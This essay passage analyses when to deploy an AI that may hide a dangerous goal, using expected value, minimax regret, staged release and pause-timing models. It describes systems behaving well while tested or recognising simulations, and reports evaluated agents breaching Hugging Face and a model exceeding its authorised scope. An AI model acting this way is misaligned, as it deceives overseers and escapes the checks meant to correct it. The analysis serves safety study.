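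To use the theorem, the developer would need many increasingly severe catastrophic hypotheses. Suppose the mildest has a probability of 1% and a loss of 1,000, and each further hypothesis is half as likely and twice as bad. Each adds 10 to the expected loss, so an endless list makes the expected loss infinite. If the list stops after six hypotheses, at a loss of 32,000, full deployment is worth about 98 − 60 = 38. If it stops after eleven, at about a million, deployment is worth about 98 − 110 = −12, so the decision depends on where the list ends, as Weitzman would expect. But the probabilities are invented, and no statistical argument like his shows that they must fall this slowly.

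The harm an AI system could do to people probably has a limit, because it cannot kill more people than exist. Extinction would also prevent all future lives. If humanity could otherwise have lasted a very long time, this might make the loss enormously larger, but it would still be finite unless the future was infinitely long or valuable. Treating the loss as infinite would forbid any action with the slightest chance of causing extinction, and any failure to act with the slightest chance of allowing it, which few people would accept. Clarke (2015), in *Climate policy decisions under uncertainty*, compares the use of very large losses in climate policy to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they have so much to gain if he exists and so little to lose if he doesn't.

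A finite loss can still justify great caution. If C is a million times B, full deployment has a positive expected value only when p is below about one in a million. Behavioural tests that cannot distinguish K from G could never show that p is that low. A developer can therefore use ordinary expected-value reasoning to defend not deploying, if it has good reason to admit K as a hypothesis and to think the loss is that much larger than the gain.

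### Minimax regret in climate policy

Climate planners can also choose a policy without estimating the probabilities that Weitzman needs. Manski describes a choice between moderate cuts in emissions, which cost less but allow more warming, and aggressive cuts, which cost more but allow less. In 2021, he, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio proposed treating disagreement among climate models as partial identification and using minimax regret to choose a policy, so that planners would not have to decide how likely each model was to be right.

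Clarke's simpler calculation shows how minimax regret works when the loss is bounded. Suppose that cutting emissions costs 2 and that severe climate change would cause a loss of 10. The cuts may prevent the loss, turn out to be unnecessary, or fail. If they are unnecessary or fail, the regret from making them is 2. If they would have worked, the regret from not making them is 10 − 2 = 8. Minimax regret therefore favours the cuts, as it does whenever the loss is more than twice the cost.

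Maximin leads to the opposite choice, which is to do nothing. At worst, making the cuts loses 12, because the loss happens anyway and adds to their cost, while doing nothing can lose no more than 10. Clarke concludes that this form of precaution would rule out any climate policy that might fail, however small the chance.

He considers all-or-nothing cuts, but his example extends to partial ones. If both the cost and the protection are proportional to m, the fraction of the full cuts made, the regret is 8(1 − m) when cuts would work and 2m when they would not. Setting m at 80% makes the two equal and lowers the largest regret from 2 to 1.6. If the loss were 100 instead of 10, the fraction would be 98%, and it approaches 100% as the loss grows.

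This is the developer's hedge in another form. The cost of the cuts corresponds to B, the gain the developer gives up by holding back, and the 8 that successful cuts would save corresponds to C. Making 80% of the cuts is like withholding 80% of a deployment. The comparison depends on the assumption of proportional harm, which fits emissions better than it fits many AI systems. Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to the warming, though the climate may also have thresholds beyond which an ice sheet collapses.

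## Whether limited deployment reveals a dangerous goal in time

Governments can cut emissions a little, watch the climate and adjust. A developer that deploys in stages similarly counts on signs of K appearing, if K is true, while the deployment is still small. Whether they appear that early depends on where the evidence comes from.

Some evidence arrives with time, whether or not the developer deploys its system. For example, researchers might find a better way to read a model's goal from its internal workings. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, call this "independent learning", and Arrow and Fisher's original argument for waiting assumed it. Other evidence appears only because people are using the system. Economists call the first kind of learning "learning by waiting" and the second "learning by doing", which for an AI system means learning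 by deploying it.

### A test that misses some dangerous systems

The case for waiting was calculated for a perfect test, and real tests miss things. Suppose that a test detects K with probability s when K is true and never raises a false alarm. If the developer would deploy after a clean result, waiting for the test is worth

(1 − p)B − p(1 − s)C,

and deploying now is worth b + (1 − p)B − pC, where b is the benefit earned in the early period. Waiting is therefore better when

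psC > b.

With p at 5%, C at 1,000 and b at 10, s must exceed 20%.

| Chance of detecting K (s) | Value of waiting | Probability of K after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 5% |
| 20% | 55 | 4.0% |
| 50% | 70 | 2.6% |
| 90% | 90 | 0.5% |
| 100% | 95 | 0% |

Deploying now is worth 55 in every case. A test that caught only one dangerous system in three would therefore be worth waiting for, although most of the danger would remain.

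A more pessimistic developer needs a better test. If p is 20%, the developer will not deploy on present evidence, and it would deploy after a clean result only if s is above 60%. A weaker test is worthless to the developer because it would hold back whatever the result. False alarms also raise the required s. If the test wrongly failed one benign system in ten, a developer with p at 5% would lose 9.5 of its expected gain, and s would have to exceed 39%.

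Repeating a weak test helps only if its failures are independent. Five independent tests that each catch 20% of dangerous systems would together catch 67%. But suppose half the probability of K belongs to systems that recognise such tests and behave well in all of them. Then no number of repetitions can raise s above 50%, and an initial 5% probability of K never falls below 2.6%, however many tests the system passes.

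The developer also has to know s. It could train some systems to have bad goals on purpose and count how many the test catches. The result would be useful, but a goal that arose by accident might not show up in the same way.

### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which people learn about a new technology by waiting. Each sector can keep its old technology or adopt the new one, whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case each sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. The date of any disaster does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology, so each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen.

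The model's numerical example starts with a 20% probability of disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology are then stuck with it. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a disaster is coming falls to 8.4% after 20 years without one and to 3.3% after 40. In the model, society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least harm. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, adoption under the model's formula is about 3% of sectors after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40.

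If the new technology grows 1.8 percentage points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The model assumes that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster growth means a worse disaster and slows adoption. Adoption also slows because, when output is growing quickly, the output lost to a short delay is small compared with future output. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth speeds adoption instead.

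These dates depend on the assumed speed of learning, and Acemoglu and Lensman present them as an illustration. A more serious problem in applying the model to K is that the timing of the model's disaster doesn't depend on deployment. K's catastrophe requires deployment, so if the developer keeps the system switched off, a year without a catastrophe is no evidence about K. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology without adopting it widely. This is plausible for disinformation, which a few early users can demonstrate. Waiting helps reveal a system's goal only if researchers make progress in the meantime, and nobody knows how fast they will.

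### Learning by deploying

If evidence comes only from use, the prospect of learning can favour an early release. Suppose that no laboratory test would catch K, but that releasing the system to 1% of users would expose it nine times in ten, and that harm is proportional to the size of the deployment. With p at 20%, full deployment has a large expected loss. The small release earns 0.1, and loses 10 if K is true and comes to light. A clean record lowers p to 2.4%, and the developer then deploys to everyone. The whole plan is worth

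0.1 + 80 − 0.2 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000) = 58.3,

compared with 0 for never deploying. A developer that would otherwise have refused should release a little. With p at 5%, the same plan is worth about 90, against 55 for deploying to everyone at once.

This reverses the usual lesson about irreversible choices, that the prospect of learning more is a reason to wait. In *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, Miller and Lad (1984) used a Bayesian approach to examine how learning affects that lesson. Fisher and Hanemann found, in the published version of their own paper, that quasi-option value remains positive under a surprisingly wide range of assumptions about learning. But a positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting, and here a small release may be worth more than waiting.

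The example assumed that a tiny release is very informative. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the less favourable assumption that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of full adoption. A release to 1% of users would then expose K only 1% of the time. Finding no harm would lower p from 20% to 19.8%, too little to change the decision, and the release would lose about 1.9 on average.

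Gans's model has two periods, and harm recurs in each period in which people use a harmful system. If they can stop using it, they should adopt it either fully or not at all in the first period. Learning makes them more willing to try. With a benefit of 100 in each period and a net loss of 1,000 if the system is harmful, and no discounting, the highest acceptable probability of harm rises from 9.1% to 16.7%. If they cannot stop, learning makes optimists more cautious and pessimists bolder. At a 5% probability of harm, the best first-period adoption falls from 100% to 95%, and at 10% it rises from zero to 45%. (Two formulas in the January 2024 draft contain algebraic slips, so these figures come directly from its payoffs.)

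Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover the harm without anyone adopting the system.

| Effect of learning on early adoption | People can stop using the system | People cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| By deploying | More | Less for optimists, more or the same for pessimists |
| In the lab | No change | Less for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Whether it is better to learn about a harm before deployment or through it depends on the harm. Laboratory tests can find many defects in a drug or a building material, but they may miss what happens when millions of people change their behaviour in response to a new product. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, gives job losses as an example of a harm that is hard to assess without real deployment. Such harms are usually visible as they grow,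 and governments can respond. The loss under K is unrecoverable, so discovering the danger is useful only if it happens before the loss.

A limited deployment reveals a dangerous goal in time only if a warning comes before a catastrophe. Suppose that during a small deployment, a dangerous system produces noticeable warnings nine times as often as catastrophes. The developer then has a 90% chance of getting a warning first. If the system produces no warnings, that chance is zero, no matter how small the deployment is or how closely the developer watches.

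Starting with a limited release does not work if the harm stays the same size however small the deployment is, even if the release would certainly expose K. If one copy can cause the full loss, releasing to 1% of users has an expected value of about −120 when p is 20%, because under K the catastrophe happens at the same time as the discovery.

Advice to "start small" often assumes that the loss will be limited. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a company that can adopt an AI product now, run a pilot or wait. The pilot is worthwhile when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs, and a company that abandons the pilot loses only that cost. That limit is a reasonable assumption for a company trying out office software, but the developer of an AI that may have a dangerous goal would have to show that the loss from its own pilot is limited too.

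### When a clean record teaches nothing

If G and K produce the same behaviour until the deployment is large, s is zero at every earlier stage. The early stages may then be safe, but they leave p unchanged, so the step to full deployment carries all the original risk.

The developer may mistake a clean record for evidence against K. Suppose p is 20% and the developer believes that each stage would expose K half the time. After three clean stages, the developer would put p at 3% and expect full deployment to be worth about 67. If the stages could not have exposed K, p is still 20% and full deployment is worth −120. The mistake comes entirely from the assumed value of s, which the stages cannot check.

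K might stay hidden for two reasons. A capable system could behave well because it expects the developer to withdraw it otherwise, or it might lack the opportunity to do harm. In the grid example, loosening a few safety thresholds at one substation might have no visible effect, and the trouble would start only when the agent ran most of the network. A good simulation could reveal the problem if the system had only lacked opportunity, but a system that was behaving well to avoid withdrawal might recognise the simulation and keep behaving well.

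A developer could learn more from a small stage by making it resemble full deployment, with real access and little supervision, but the system could also do the most harm under those conditions. The best stages would let a dangerous system try something that it believes will work but that cannot cause an unrecoverable loss. When the system is very capable, it is hard to be sure either that it believes the attempt will work or that the loss would be recoverable.

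The developer's incentives make this problem worse. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a company that learns privately about a technology as it develops it, and a regulator that does not know what the company might learn. The company wants to go further than society would at the same level of confidence. The worst case for the regulator is learning that produces "weak optimism". The company sees no disaster, becomes slightly more confident, and continues, although the regulator would stop if it held the same beliefs.

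In the running example, a developer that bears only a tenth of the loss breaks even at a probability of 50%, whereas society breaks even at 9.1%. If months without incident lower p from 40% to 30% and then to 20%, p is always below the developer's break-even point but above society's, so the developer has a reason to continue throughout even though society does not.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the worst-case loss can be unlimited under a tax that rises steadily with development, because the company may receive just enough good news to keep paying the tax. They recommend a fixed limit on development, with no extra charge for each step below it. The company can then stop early if it receives bad news, but it cannot go past the limit, however optimistic it is. The regulator can move the limit if it learns something too.

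### A speed limit on deployment

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning by waiting and learning by deploying in one model. In each period, a company chooses the level of a technology, such as the number of people using an AI system. It can keep or raise the level but never lower it. Information accumulates both as the level rises and as time passes, and the two can interact. For example, a side effect might appear only after many people have used the technology for long enough, and it might change how people interpret earlier results.

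The regulator first works out, using only its own information, the deployment path it would choose if it controlled the technology. That path becomes a cap, which the regulator raises as evidence arrives, and the company may go more slowly. In the example with an informative small release and p at 20%, the cap would start at 1% of users, then rise to 100% after a clean record or stay at 1% after a warning.

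The first theorem states that no other policy guarantees society more than the cap does, whatever else the company might learn and however much keener than society it is to deploy. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The regulator could then do no better than impose its own preferred path, so no policy can guarantee more than that path is worth. The harder step is to show that the cap guarantees this much. A company that stays below the cap has either received bad news or wants to keep its options open. Since it gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, any reason strong enough to hold it back is also a good enough reason for society.

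A regulator might announce a rule and later prefer to replace it, and a company that expected the change could exploit it. The second theorem shows that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive cap is the only policy that gives the best guarantee and that the regulator never has reason to replace.

Both theorems assume that the company knows at least as much as the regulator, that the two start from the same probabilities, and that the regulator can enforce the cap. They also assume that the technology is either good or bad, and that more of it is always better in the first case and worse in the second. These assumptions are fairly ordinary in economics. The theorems are of limited use here because their guarantee covers uncertainty about the company's learning but takes the regulator's own learning as given. To set the cap, the regulator must already know how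 likely a release of each size is to reveal a problem. If small releases reveal nothing about K and no other evidence arrives over time, the model does not support gradual deployment. With linear payoffs, the best cap would then be zero when p is 20% and 100% when p is 5%.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a technology that can become safer over time, perhaps because researchers find a way to control it. In that case, the cap keeps its advantages, and slow deployment has a purpose even if nobody learns anything about the system's goal.

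They judge in hindsight that the 2023 call for a six-month pause on training was premature, since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and developers have learnt much by building them. Developers have indeed learnt a lot about capabilities and ordinary failures. But the absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence about K, because there would also have been no catastrophe if K were true and the systems were not yet able to act on a dangerous goal.

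### Traps in learning theory

Computer scientists who study how agents learn pose the problem more strictly. They usually measure an agent by its regret, and they consider a learning method good if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The agent achieves this by trying every option enough times to find out what works. The method fails if an option it tries is a trap, a mistake from which the agent can never recover.

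Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.5 a round by staying in a room, and can leave through a door that locks behind it. The next room gives a reward of 1 a round in one possible world and nothing in the other, and the agent can't tell which world it is in without going through. If it never goes through, its regret after T rounds is 0.5T in the good world. If it goes through at once, its regret is 0.5T in the bad one. If it goes through later, or at a random time, its regrets in the two worlds still add up to 0.5T, so one of them must be at least 0.25T. The agent therefore can't guarantee an average regret below 0.25 a round, however long it runs. If the door did not lock, the agent could look into the next room and come back, and the reward it lost by looking would become negligible over time.

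Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2021), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove more generally that an agent guaranteed to perform as well as possible in the long run in any computable environment has to keep exploring. Under an assumption about how dangerous its actual environment is, this exploration will destroy or incapacitate the agent with probability 1. They propose an agent that is guaranteed only to approach the performance of a mentor who can show it what to do.

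*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) examines how much help such an agent needs. The payoff in each round is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to keep the product of these chances high. In general, it must either keep asking the mentor at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe. The paper also gives a method for cases where the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn and the agent can apply an answer to similar situations. Under this method, both the agent's regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help approach zero.

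The developer is like the agent at the door. Its tests give the same results under G and K, and if a single copy can cause the full loss, any deployment is as irreversible as going through the door. Asking for help would mean consulting someone who can recognise the danger without triggering it. Nobody can yet reliably read a system's goal directly, but an engineer could review each change the grid agent proposes to a safety threshold. This would give some protection without settling whether K is true. It would fail if the agent found a harmful change that the engineer considered safe, which becomes more likely as the agent becomes more capable than its reviewers.

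### When a pause should come

A developer that decides to pause for research also has to choose when. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that is building ever more capable AI and can stop for some months to work on safety. The work produces knowledge that makes all later models less dangerous. During the pause, the current model remains in use and could still cause a catastrophe. A short pause reduces the total risk when

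m × A > w,

where m is the monthly rate at which research reduces later danger, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running the present model for another month. Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe that has not yet happened. A total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H).

In Gan's scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a total hazard of 1.386. A month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of later hazard, which corresponds to a rate m of about 0.086, and running the first model adds about 0.002 of hazard a month. Pausing at the start therefore saves about 0.117 of hazard a month. The saving shrinks as development proceeds and disappears just before month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and little later hazard remains for research to reduce.

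This seems to conflict with Bostrom's suggestion of pausing once researchers can study a very advanced system. Gan calculates when a later pause would be better, assuming a 12-month pause during which the company switches its capabilities research to safety. If research becomes three times as productive by the end of development, the best time to start the pause is still the beginning. If half of early knowledge also becomes useless for later models, the best time moves to month 9. Starting then instead of at the beginning reduces the risk by only about three more percentage points (48 instead of 45).

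The scenario's main numbers come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says that these numbers are not estimates. The figure for research productivity is the weakest, because nobody has measured it. If m is zero, a pause only adds the danger of running the current model for longer. A developer that spent its pause repeating behavioural tests that cannot separate G from K would have an m close to zero. Gan also finds that a regulator cannot promise both a strict limit on monthly danger and a deadline for development unless it can rule out very low productivity.

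For a system not yet in use, w should be close to zero, which favours pausing before deployment. But w also includes any danger from the research itself.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave leading models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. The models told the two apart much better than chance, though not as well as people did. Current models therefore have access to the signal that Santos-Grueiro's theorem requires. The study does not show that they behave differently because of it, or that any of them has a dangerous goal.

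Testing can itself cause harm, although the two-period example assumed it was harmless. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

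The incident somewhat supports learning from limited exposure, because the misbehaviour came to light while the damage was still recoverable, but a week's delay would be far too long if the harm were unrecoverable. The incident is much weaker evidence about the agents' goal. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, which fits both an agent with a narrow interest in its score and one that would do far worse things with more access.

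In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classed its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as having reached the "Critical" level of its own scale for cyber-security capabilities. It first released the model to a limited set of organisations and kept the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. This resembles staged deployment, but OpenAI restricted the model's capabilities, so a first stage without incidents would mainly show that the restrictions work, not what the model would do without them.

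Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the public release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Internal tests can therefore expose some kinds of misbehaviour before public release, and a developer will sometimes act on the result. In the earlier calculation, this means s is above zero for failures of that kind. One detected failure cannot show how far above zero it is, because that depends on how many dangerous systems pass the same tests, and nobody has identified those systems.
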